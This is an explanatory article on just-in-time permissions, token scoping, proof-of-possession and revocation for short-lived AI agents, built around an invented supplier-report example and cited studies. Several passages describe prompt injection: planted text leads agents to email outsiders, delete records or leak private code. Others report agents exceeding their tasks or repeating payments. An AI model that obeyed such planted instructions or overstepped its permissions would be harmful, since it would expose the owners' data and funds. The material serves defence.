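# Revocation and just-in-time access for short-lived AI agents

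## Short-lived agents and the credentials they carry

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model might search a database, read the results, edit a file and send a message, choosing again after each step. A person or another agent creates a short-lived agent for a single task, and it ends when the work is finished, seconds or hours later. It can do very little without permission to use outside systems such as databases and mailboxes. Just-in-time access means granting that permission only when a task needs it, and only for that task. Revocation means withdrawing permission before it expires.

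Just-in-time access and revocation are older than language models. Companies lend a technician administrator rights for an evening, and block the pass of someone who leaves the company. Agents make both practices harder because an agent may exist for less time than a person needs to read a warning about it, and because it can start other agents, sometimes on machines that another company runs.

### How a call reaches a tool

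The host, the program that runs the model, gives the model descriptions of the available tools. To call a tool, the model writes a structured text request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The host attaches a credential and sends the request to a gateway, a checkpoint in front of the tool that accepts or refuses each call (security engineers call it a "policy enforcement point"). If the gateway accepts the call, the tool runs and its result goes back into the model's input, where it may change what the model does next.

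*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, places the permission decision at the tool call. It defines a tool call broadly, as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so looking up an invoice counts as much as paying it. The review also separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which settles whether the caller may do what it asks. Even after a gateway verifies that a call comes from a genuine agent with a valid token, there may be good reason to refuse it, because the person behind the agent never delegated that operation. These decisions can involve a great many tools. The review cites a count of 177,436 that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, all in public repositories for the Model Context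 Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

In larger jobs, an orchestrating agent splits a person's goal into parts and hands some of them to other agents, each of which may have its own identity and credentials. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, contrast this with conventional distributed software, where the programmer fixes in the code which component calls which. An orchestrating agent makes these choices while it runs, based on plain-language instructions and what its tools return, so nobody can list beforehand all the agents that a job will create or the tools they will call. Permission for one way of reaching a goal also does not necessarily cover another. For example, an agent that processes records on the company's own machines and one that uploads them to a hosted service may produce identical reports, but the upload gives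 the records to an outsider.

### Credentials

A credential is data that a program presents to show who it is or what it may do. The most common kind is the token, a string of characters that a service called the issuer creates. The issuer also records which tokens it has withdrawn. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The gateway does not check that the presenter is the agent for which the issuer made the token, so anyone who copies a bearer token out of a log file can use it.

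Each token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits (a narrow one might be "read invoices from supplier 114"), and usually a time to live, the period after which it expires. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a range from static credentials that last for an agent's whole session to tokens that expire automatically. Some systems keep credentials in a separate vault so that the agent is never exposed to them directly. Overall, the survey finds that builders of agent software still handle secrets without standard practices, and that sharing secrets among several agents makes it harder to keep each agent's permissions small and to trace which agent used which secret.

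Delegation means that one party passes some of its permissions to another. Each grant is called a delegation edge because the parties can be drawn as points and the grants as arrows between them. Starting an agent is separate from delegating to it. An agent may start a helper without giving it any permissions, or delegate to a service that was already running. How much permission a new agent receives from its parent varies between systems.

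### The supplier report

An invented example shows how these pieces work together. A finance manager starts an agent, P, to prepare a report on the company's suppliers, and P starts two helpers to share the work.

| Agent | Work | Source of its permission | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | plans and assembles the report | the finance manager | the manager's company |
| R | reads invoices | P, which starts it | the manager's company |
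| M | mails the report | P, which starts it | the manager's company |
| S | converts currencies | R and M, which both delegate to it | the manager's company |
| T | translates | M, which delegates to it | another company |
| U | does part of the translation | T, which starts it | another company |

Agent R runs for 40 seconds and makes 20 calls a second, 800 in all. The issuer creates R's token when R starts and gives it a time to live of 300 seconds, so the token stays valid for 260 seconds after R stops.

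The edge from M to T crosses between two administrative domains, each made up of the systems that one organisation controls and whose records it can see. The manager's company can see that M delegated to T, but it has no record of U. A permission that holds at one of these boundaries also does not automatically hold at the next. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a report-writing assistant whose access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Here, R may be allowed to read the bank details on an invoice without M being allowed to send them to T.

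### Four lifetimes

R runs for 40 seconds, but its credential is valid for 300. The issuer has to set the credential's lifetime before R starts, without knowing how many invoices R will find. A credential that expires partway through would interrupt the job, so a cautious engineer guesses high. For the remaining 260 seconds, the credential has no legitimate user, and a thief with a copy could make 5,200 calls at R's pace.

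The task lasts from the manager's request until the report is out or the manager gives it up. It can last much longer than an agent does. R, for example, stops running before M writes its first email. The task can also end before the agent does. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed its plan. If P drops a supplier from the report while R is reading that supplier's invoices, R keeps running and its token stays valid, even though the work that justified both is no longer needed.

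Effects are the lasting changes that an agent causes outside itself, such as a payment, a deleted file or, for M, a delivered email. An effect's lifetime begins when the change takes hold and ends when someone reverses it, which rarely happens with an email. An effect may begin well after the agent has ended. If M asks the mail server to deliver the report at eight the next morning, the email goes out even though M has stopped and its token has expired by then. Overnight, the manager may have withdrawn approval or a supplier's contact may have changed. Zhou and Zhang give both as reasons why a queued message may no longer be valid.

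### Four events

People loosely describe process exit, cancellation, expiry and revocation as "stopping" an agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a preprint about shutting down agents that pass work to others, separates what each event establishes from what it leaves open, roughly as follows.

| Event | What has happened | What may still be live |
|---|---|---|
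| Process exit | one program has stopped running | its token, agents it started, messages it put in a queue |
| Cancellation | a request to stop a task has reached the service that runs it | the work itself, and every token |
| Expiry | a token's time to live has run out | the agent, other tokens that stem from this one, work that a service has already accepted |
| Revocation | the issuer has withdrawn a token early | the agent, gateways that have not yet learned of the withdrawal, other tokens that stem from this one, work that a service has already accepted |

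Cancellation can easily mislead the manager because it comes with an acknowledgement. If the manager presses a stop button, P passes the request on to its helpers. Zhu and Wang explain that under the current MCP specification, cancelling a task changes its recorded state, and the systems involved catch up eventually. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for messages between agents, specifies only an attempt to cancel. Zhu and Wang do not regard this as a flaw, since a remote service may already have passed a point of no return. But an acknowledgement from T establishes only that T accepted or attempted the change, and nothing about U.

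The great advantage of expiry is that nobody has to act. R's token stops working after 300 seconds even if everyone has forgotten about R. However, that time limit is not tied to when the task ends. *Agentic AI Identity Management Approach* (Huang, 2025), an opinion piece by the head of an AI consultancy, describes a hypothetical medical-records agent whose credentials cover only the patients it needs and expire automatically "after completion". A time to live cannot do that on its own. Some other component would have to detect that the work is complete and notify the issuer to withdraw the credential, which is revocation rather than expiry.

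The issuer records a revocation first, and the revocation must then reach the gateway, which is usually a different machine. If an administrator revokes R's token at second 10, R keeps running, but its calls fail once the revocation reaches the gateway. S may keep working, since R may already have obtained a separate token for it. Zhu and Wang list such derived credentials, along with cached permissions, among the things that revoking a single token does not address.

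### Why identity management for employees fits badly

Companies built their procedures for giving and removing access around staff. When someone joins, a new personnel record triggers the setup of an account. When that person changes roles or leaves, an update to the record triggers a change to their access or its removal. Every few months, a manager reviews a list to confirm who still needs which access.

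All of this assumes that people stay far longer than the procedure takes. In the about 90 days between two quarterly reviews, 194,400 agents with R's lifespan could run one after another, and the reviewer would find at most the one running at that moment. No personnel record marks R's start, because P started it without asking anyone, and none marks its end. U never enters the company's directory.

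Huang makes a related complaint about two underlying protocols. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access without handing over a password, and SAML lets one organisation vouch for a user's login to another. He argues that both suit people and fixed machines, because they trust a party for the rest of the session once it has authenticated. This seems too sweeping for OAuth, since an issuer can make its tokens narrow and brief, and MCP's authorization specification builds on OAuth 2.1. Zhou and Zhang describe the gap more exactly, saying that the scopes MCP and A2A standardise are coarse, while newer research mechanisms tie permission to particular operations.

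The number of agents adds to the difficulty. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, includes a snapshot of the company's own operations. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent lasts an hour, that implies about 720,000 new agents a day; if each lasts 40 seconds, about 65 million. The figure comes from a single company that measures itself and builds the agents it uses, so it is better evidence that a company can run this many agents than that companies usually do.

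People cannot look at each of these agents, so software does most of the checking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic screens every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. A separate check after the fact flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a human, according to Mint.

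A company can easily fit agents into its old procedures by creating one permanent account with every permission that any reporting task might need, and letting P, R, M and all their successors use it. The account will pass each quarterly review because it has an owner and is in constant use. But R can now send mail and M can read every invoice, the account still works at night when no report is due, and revoking it halts every task that shares it. Permission that exists whether or not any task needs it is called standing access.

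## Just-in-time access: issuing permission when a task needs it

Companies already have an alternative to standing access for their human administrators, who request extra rights for a particular job and lose them afterwards. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) extends the idea to programs and AI agents in an explainer from IBM, which sells software for this purpose. A just-in-time system has to grant permission only for the task at hand and remove it once the task no longer needs it.

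A short time to live does not by itself make access just-in-time. Suppose the permanent reporting account uses tokens that expire after five minutes, and its software fetches a new one every four minutes. The account always has a valid token, so it still has standing access.

Least privilege, a much older principle of computer security, is that a program should hold only the permissions its work requires. People usually apply it to breadth, meaning which records and operations the permissions cover. An account that can only read supplier 114's invoices is narrow, but it still has standing access if it can read them all year. Giving R access to the whole accounting database for exactly 40 seconds would be well timed but far too broad. Badman and Kosinski call limits on breadth "just enough access" and write that most just-in-time systems limit both breadth and time. Accounts usually hold many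 permissions they don't use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used 1% of the permissions they held.

A system that grants permissions on request but never revokes them also falls short. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 12 workflows they wrote themselves, each with four to seven steps. They counted one unit of exposure whenever an agent could use a permission at a step that did not need it.

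| How the agent gets permissions | Mean exposure | Part of it after the permission's last use | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything in its field, from the start | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| each one at first use, never removed | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| each one for the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting until first use halved the exposure compared with granting all the task's permissions at the start, but the agent still kept permissions it had finished using. The zeros follow from the design, because the software had a list of what each step required in advance, and no workflow needed the same permission twice. Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, through one simulated mail task, in which a planted delivery receipt contained a request to send a second email to an outsider. The model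 sent the email in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where the permission ended with its step.

### One grant to R

In the supplier report, a complete grant to R could go like this:

1. P starts R. The platform that runs them both gives R a document that proves which program R is. The document does not open any invoices.
2. R sends the document to the issuer and requests a named action on a named resource: read the invoices of supplier 114, for the supplier report.
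3. A policy engine, the software that applies the company's access rules, checks whether the finance manager may read these invoices, whether P delegated this work to R, and whether the request fits the report.
4. The issuer creates a token with that scope and a time to live of 300 seconds.
5. R presents the token with each of its 800 calls. Each time, the gateway compares the requested action and resource with the token's scope.
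6. R finishes at second 40. The platform notifies the issuer, which withdraws the token. If the notification gets lost, the token expires at second 300.

The policy decision is the hard part. A person who wants access to something sensitive can wait for an administrator's approval, but Badman and Kosinski point out that a program making thousands of requests a day cannot. For routine requests, the company writes rules beforehand and software applies them.

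Companies remove access in several ways. Some keep a shared administrator account in a vault and change its password after every use. Others give an existing account extra rights and later withdraw them, or create an account for one task and delete it afterwards. Deleting the account suits short-lived agents best because it leaves no account for a later attacker to find.

### The bootstrap problem and SPIFFE

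R has to prove its identity before the issuer will give it a token, but it seems to need a credential already to do that. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. An engineer could get around it by storing a password in R's program files, but the password would work before R started and after it ended, and anyone who copied it could use it.

The usual answer is to separate identity from permission. R first receives an identity that only lets it authenticate. The issuer grants permission to act only after checking the user, the policy and the particular request. Someone who steals R's identity can request anything R could, but each request still has to pass the policy check.

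SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving such identities to running programs, which it calls workloads. Each workload gets a SPIFFE ID made up of a trust domain (usually one organisation's systems) and a path within it, such as "reporting/invoice-reader". The ID comes in a signed document called an SVID. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, an SVID is either an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, or a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of structured text.

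R needs no password to collect its SVID. In SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, a helper program on each machine first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When R contacts the helper, the helper identifies the calling process through the operating system and looks up properties such as its user account. If these match an entry that an administrator registered earlier, R gets an SVID, which it can then exchange for other credentials. *AI Identity* gives the example of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets. Since version 1.21, Vault has accepted an SVID and returned its own token, so an agent can fetch a secret without needing another secret to log in to Vault.

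An SVID establishes which program is calling, but the tool's owner also needs to know which user and task the call is for. Surapani and colleagues find this gap in workload identity generally. If R and M are two copies of the same program with different instructions, they may receive the same ID unless an administrator registers them separately. For agents at other companies, the manager's company would also have to decide whether to trust documents from T's trust domain.

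*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a scheme for governing machine identities, with the target that agents never possess a credential at rest. R does not strictly meet this target, because it holds an SVID almost from the moment it starts. But an SVID without permissions is much less valuable to steal than a database password.

### DPoP: tying a token to a key

The token that R receives may still be a bearer token, which works for anyone who copies it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised as RFC 9449, ties the token to a cryptographic key. R generates a key pair and keeps the private key. When R requests a token, it gives the issuer the public key, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of that key into the token.

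For every call, R then signs a short proof with its private key. The proof contains the type of request, the address, the time, a single-use identifier, and a fingerprint of the token. The gateway checks the signature against the key fingerprint in the token and rejects any proof whose identifier it has seen before. Someone who has the token but not the private key cannot produce a valid proof.

This largely closes the 260-second gap after R stops. R's private key disappears from memory when R stops, so a thief who has only the token can make none of the 5,200 calls that a bearer token would have allowed. A thief who took over R while it was running could have made it sign proofs in advance, but the gateway can block these by requiring every proof to include a random value that the gateway recently issued.

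Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, built a test service with DPoP that correctly handled all eight cases tried on it, including a stolen token, a repeated proof and a wrong address. However, the proof does not cover the request body, which would usually contain the amount of a payment. DPoP also cannot help when the agent that holds the key is the problem. If someone tricks R into making the wrong request, R signs a valid proof for it.

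### Deriving the scope from the task

Before a policy engine can check whether R's request fits the report, somebody has to work out which permissions the report requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small model can do this from the task description. The test uses 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. There are 15 permissions, and each task has a label listing the minimum set it needs. Each permission is weighted 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the 15 weights add up to 31. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

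Compared with granting all 15 permissions to every agent, limiting each agent to what its department might need reduced the total weight of permissions by 27.9%. When an agent received a permission only if both the department's limit and the model allowed it, the reduction was 84.4%. The average agent then held permissions weighing just under 5, of which about 0.5 was unnecessary.

The 84.4% figure overstates the system's performance because it counts every permission removed, including those that tasks needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. In this test, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one necessary permission, so the agents would have failed or had to ask for more. Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that a task needed,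 had to be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that Noyan prompted with six examples, only 11% of tasks lacked a necessary permission, but 42% received at least one they did not need.

All 600 tasks are legitimate, and the same six departments appear in training and testing, so the results may not carry over to a new department or a hostile request. Noyan expects the model to grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description.

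### Enforcing the scope against a misled agent

An attacker who can mislead an agent does not need to steal its token. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a line on an invoice telling R to delete the supplier's records. Hagverdiyev's main experiment tests what a gateway can still prevent once a model has followed such an instruction.

Tests of agent security often rerun the whole agent under each policy, which mixes chance differences between runs with the effect of the policy. For example, the model might try to delete a file in one run and only read it in another. Hagverdiyev instead recorded the model's request once and submitted it under four conditions, restoring the test system to the same starting state each time. The conditions were a broad token without limits on actions, a scoped token, a scoped token with DPoP, and a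 scoped token with a separate policy engine.

The experiment ran five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ten times on each of 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In about 6,400 decisions after reading the planted text, the models made 2,054 requests outside their task. With the broad token, 1,649 of those requests went through. The rate ranged from 8.9% of valid decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under each of the three scoped conditions, none went through, and the gateway refused no request that the task permitted. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of attempts, but the experiment did not check whether they finished the task.

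Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result for a correctly built gateway that knows the right scope. The result is good evidence that a gateway can contain a model that has already been misled, at least for these small models and fairly simple attacks. Because researchers wrote every scope by hand, it is no evidence that software can infer scope from a task description. In a further trial on six tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under broad permission and in none of 24 under scoped permission. But the comparison is weak because the agents completed their real work in only five of the runs under broad permission and six under scoped permission.

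Combining inference with enforcement is harder than doing either alone. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a task description into structured rules, and a logic solver then checks each action before it runs. The system refuses whenever the description leaves the risk unclear. It was right in 90.5% of 801 cases, but most of those cases called for a refusal. In a set of 359 tasks, it allowed only 2 of the 56 harmless ones and scored 84.4%, the same as a crude text filter that refused everything. It made no mistakes on 225 other cases with more structured information.

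### Why just-in-time access should reduce harm

The argument for just-in-time access is that neither a thief nor a misled agent can use a permission that does not exist. If R can read one supplier's invoices for 40 seconds instead of every invoice all year, an attacker has much less to gain from R's access. But this depends on four assumptions, each open to a serious objection: that someone can tell what the task needs before the agent acts, that the policy engine can assess each request, that people receive few enough requests to review them properly, and that the issuer is available when agents need it.

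### Knowing the task in advance

A manager who asks for a supplier report does not list the records it will require. R may open an invoice, find that the supplier has changed its name, and need the records of a company that nobody mentioned. Vague instructions make it even harder to predict which permissions a task will need. Hagverdiyev cites a test of PAuth, a system that derives permissions from written tasks. PAuth authorised 71 of 100 tasks without further help when it used the original descriptions, and all 100 after researchers made the descriptions more precise.

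R can instead ask for each permission as the need arises, so that only the next step has to be known. Parkinson and colleagues propose such a design, which nobody has tested yet. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more temporarily, up to a boundary its owner has set. In their example, it may borrow read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20, and it can return either one early.

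This answers most of the objection but creates many more requests. The policy engine also has to evaluate them based partly on the agent's own description of what it needs, which planted text may have influenced.

### Requests that add up

Suppose the report covers 40 suppliers and R requests access to a different supplier's invoices each second. Each request is narrow and fits the task. But each token lasts 300 seconds, so R finishes with 40 valid tokens that together give access to all the invoices in the report. A policy engine that checks each request separately would approve the whole series. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this capability creep, in which an agent gathers permissions over a series of authorised calls until their combined effect exceeds what anyone intended.

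Removing each token promptly helps, because R would then hold one supplier's token at a time, but what R has already read stays in the model's input. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

One remedy is to forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. Noyan tried rules such as barring an agent that can read a database from sending web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work requires both. The rules had no effect while the trained model was choosing permissions, because it never chose a forbidden pair. Without the model, the rules reduced three departments' weighted permissions by 11.5 to 13.6%, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden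 pair, and the agent had the other only because its department did.

Parkinson and colleagues would make the issuer remember an agent's history instead. In their proposal, borrowed permissions use up a budget, and the issuer multiplies the cost of each new one by

h = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−Δt/T)

The sum runs over all earlier requests, Δt is the time since each of them, λ sets the size of the surcharge and T is its half-life. With the paper's example values of λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes, a request made immediately after another carries a 25% surcharge, which falls to 12.5% if the second request comes half an hour later. The issuer also records which kinds of data an agent has touched. An agent that has read both untrusted text and private data cannot write to a public place, even after it has given up the permission to read.

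Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that reads a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute and gets eight, but doesn't have enough budget left for the ninth. When it tries to publish, the issuer refuses. All the figures come from a short simulation with values they picked for illustration. The rising charge against the budget would not have protected the code, since an agent can read a repository in seconds and this one held eight of them for at least 11 minutes each. They acknowledge that the fixed ban on publishing prevented the leak. The budget also gives an attacker a new way to stop an agent from working, by making it use up its budget.

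Some misuse stays within the original scope. In an early trial, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make the same legitimate payment twice, and the gateway accepted both because the scope did not limit the number of payments. An operation budget, which caps how often an agent may do something, would address that case. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, participants similarly described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions.

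### Approval fatigue

When a policy engine cannot decide, the usual fallback is to ask a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action individually took about eight seconds per action. At that pace, the finance manager would need about an hour and three quarters to approve the 800 calls in R's 40 seconds of work.

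People who face too many prompts stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or the wish to keep moving. A high rate could also mean that most requests were reasonable.

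Yan's participants were no stricter when they saw fewer prompts. Those who saw all 18 actions approved 40% of the unrequested ones. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out for review, including all seven unrequested ones, and approved 46% of those seven. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision. The 67% is not strictly comparable with the other rates, because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, but this group also blocked the fewest unrequested actions overall.

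Eighteen actions is a short session, so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. People may also have cared less because no real money or data was at stake.

Software can reduce the number of prompts by remembering earlier answers, but this gradually brings back standing access. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) looked at actions that would need approval in a fresh session and measured how many ran without it after ordinary, harmless tasks. For the coding agent Goose, the share was 100% after one task. For Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, it rose from 12% after one task to 84% after 64 tasks.

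The more promising reply is to let software settle routine requests and ask people only about risky ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but found no product that used it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, now comes close. Parkinson and colleagues would also combine related requests, so that the owner of their coding agent would see one question about 22 private repositories instead of 22 questions, making the request much easier to recognise as suspicious. For agents like R, however, people can review only a small fraction of requests, so the policy engine has to get nearly all of them right by itself.

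### When the issuer is unavailable

Just-in-time access makes every new task depend on the issuer, whereas a reporting account with standing access already holds the permissions it needs and can often keep working while the issuer is down. Anthropic reported 30,000 simultaneous agents on its own platform. If each lasted 40 seconds, as R does, the issuer would have to serve 750 new agents a second, and it would receive even more requests if agents requested permission step by step.

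Running several copies of the issuer makes an outage less likely. Companies also prepare for urgent requests that arrive when nobody is available to approve them. Badman and Kosinski describe a "break-glass" path, which grants immediate access when, for instance, a system fails overnight. The company keeps the access brief, logs it in detail and sends an alert. This path does not help if the issuer itself has failed. Opening it to agents is also dangerous, because an attacker could plant text that instructs R to declare an emergency.

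Waiting is acceptable for a supplier report, but an agent that repairs a failed payment system may not be able to wait. Its owner might reasonably give it permission in advance and accept the risk of standing access. Longer-lived tokens are a less risky compromise. R's token lasts 300 seconds, so R can finish its 40 seconds of work even if the issuer fails just after creating the token. But the issuer cannot withdraw the token while it is down, so anyone who gains control of R during the outage can use the token until it expires.

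## Expiry, checking and revocation: how much a revoked agent can still do

R's token stops working after 300 seconds whatever anyone does, so a system for withdrawing it sooner may seem unnecessary. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Software renews these credentials automatically, and nobody has to keep every gateway supplied with a list of withdrawn ones. Kasselman and colleagues work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and by September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. They also want systems to change an agent's permissions when its behaviour looks wrong, so they don't reject withdrawal altogether.

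The certificates that websites and servers use to prove their identity provide a precedent. *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* (Housley, 2024) defines a mark showing that a certificate's issuer will never publish revocation information about it. The mark is for certificates that expire before anyone could detect a problem, report it and distribute the news. Such a short lifetime is a good reason to think that revocation would arrive too late to help, but it doesn't show that the time before expiry is harmless.

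For an agent, the argument that expiry can replace revocation rests on four premises:

- The agent can do little before its credential expires.
- Once someone has withdrawn the agent's permission, the issuer refuses to renew its credential.
- No other agent holds a separate credential that stems from it.
- Nothing that the agent has set in motion outlasts the credential.

Zhu and Wang accept that expiry and revocation work when every use of a credential passes through its issuer, and when both also cover derived credentials and work a service has already accepted. The supplier report doesn't meet those conditions, because S may hold its own token and M can schedule an email for the next morning. Even for R's own token, with no helpers and no scheduled work, the premises about the window and renewal have problems.

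### How many calls fit into the window

If an administrator withdraws R's permission just after it starts and the change never reaches the gateway, R can still make all 800 of its calls. A thief who copies the token at that point and works at R's pace of 20 calls a second can make 6,000 calls before the token expires. Nothing limits the thief to that pace, and at 200 calls a second the same token would allow 60,000.

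Parakhin (2026) argues in the preprint *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that today's credentials are designed for human speed. Parakhin is a data engineer at Okta, which sells identity software. If a revoked credential keeps working for a minute, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests with it. A program that makes 100 a second can make 6,000, and one that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000. A safe lifetime for a credential therefore depends on how fast its holder can act.

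DPoP prevents most of the thief's 6,000 calls, but not the 800 that R can make itself. API Evangelist (2026), a commentary site about programming interfaces, argues that tying a token to its holder limits where the token can be used but does nothing about stale authority, meaning permission that a gateway still accepts after the issuer has withdrawn it.

Whether 800 calls are too many depends on what they do. They might be acceptable if each call looks up a public exchange rate, but they could expose the bank details of every supplier in the report. So the premise that little can happen before expiry is false for R as the issuer configured it. A much shorter lifetime could make it true, but would require more frequent renewals.

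### What happens at renewal

OAuth often uses two tokens. The agent presents an access token to the gateway. When that token expires, the agent sends a longer-lived refresh token to the issuer to get a new one. If someone has withdrawn the permission in the meantime, the issuer can refuse.

According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), revocation is extremely hard or even impossible when a gateway validates a token entirely by itself, and asking another service slows each transaction. If tokens last about five minutes, the gateway can skip the revocation check on most calls and leave it to renewal, where the delay matters less. Systems without a central identity provider have few alternatives to short-lived tokens. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody in such a system stays in contact with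 everyone who might check a credential, so there is no reliable way to broadcast its withdrawal. Current decentralised systems therefore use quick expiry and frequent reissue, which that report considers a poor fit for long-running agents.

R, by contrast, runs for 40 seconds on a 300-second token, so it never has to renew and the issuer never has a chance to refuse. Refusing renewal only stops agents that run longer than their tokens last. To check R even once, the issuer would have to set a token lifetime below 40 seconds, and a revocation just after the last renewal would still not take effect until the token expired.

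For agents that do renew, it matters which token the administrator withdraws. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, the standard also known as RFC 7009, require issuers to support the revocation of refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. Two gaps follow:

- An administrator revokes the refresh token, but the issuer cannot revoke access tokens. The agent keeps working until its current access token expires.
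- An administrator revokes the access token, and the issuer leaves the refresh token alone, as the standard permits. The agent exchanges the refresh token for a new access token and carries on.

At each renewal, the issuer also has to check whether the finance manager has cancelled the report. Kasselman and colleagues describe a renewal assessment that may examine an agent's software, machine and configuration, but an uncorrupted copy of R on the correct machine could pass all of these checks after the manager had cancelled. If the issuer does look up the manager's decision, refusing renewal works as intended, though an agent can still do damage until its current credential expires.

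### Four limits on calls after revocation

When an administrator revokes a token and the issuer records this at once, the number of further calls that succeed depends on what makes the gateway stop accepting the token. Parakhin compares four strategies. In the formulas, v is the number of calls per second, regardless of who makes them.

The issuer can notify every party that still accepts the token. Calls keep succeeding until the message arrives, so the limit is v times the network delay, d.

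A gateway can instead ask the issuer whether the token is still valid, and rely on the answer for an interval, c. In the worst case, someone revokes the token just after the gateway asks, and the gateway keeps accepting calls until the interval ends and the next answer arrives. The total is then v × (d + c).

Waiting for a token to expire requires no message. If someone revokes the token just after the issuer creates it, its whole time to live, L, remains, so the limit is v × L.

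The issuer can also attach an operation budget, which limits each credential to n calls before the agent must obtain another. If the agent has already used k of them when someone withdraws its permission, it can make n − k more before it has to renew, and the issuer then refuses. However fast the agent works, it can make at most n calls after the withdrawal.

The last column of the table uses R's speed of 20 calls a second, a network delay of half a second, a check every five seconds, a lifetime of 300 seconds and a budget of 50.

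| Strategy | Most calls after revocation | With R's token |
|---|---|---|
| Notify everyone who honours the token | v × d | 10 |
| Check with the issuer at intervals | v × (d + c) | 110 |
| Wait for expiry | v × L | 6,000 |
| Allow n calls per credential | n | 50 |

R itself stops after 800 calls, so the 6,000 applies to a thief who has copied the bearer token. All four numbers are worst cases. For example, if an administrator withdraws the token at second 100, the thief has 4,000 calls left rather than 6,000.

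Notification allows the fewest calls after revocation here. The budget would allow fewer if messages took longer than 2.5 seconds, or if the caller made more than 100 calls a second. With only a budget, an agent that makes one call a minute could keep using a revoked 50-call credential for 50 minutes, so the issuer also needs to set an expiry time. The limit is then n or v × L, whichever is smaller.

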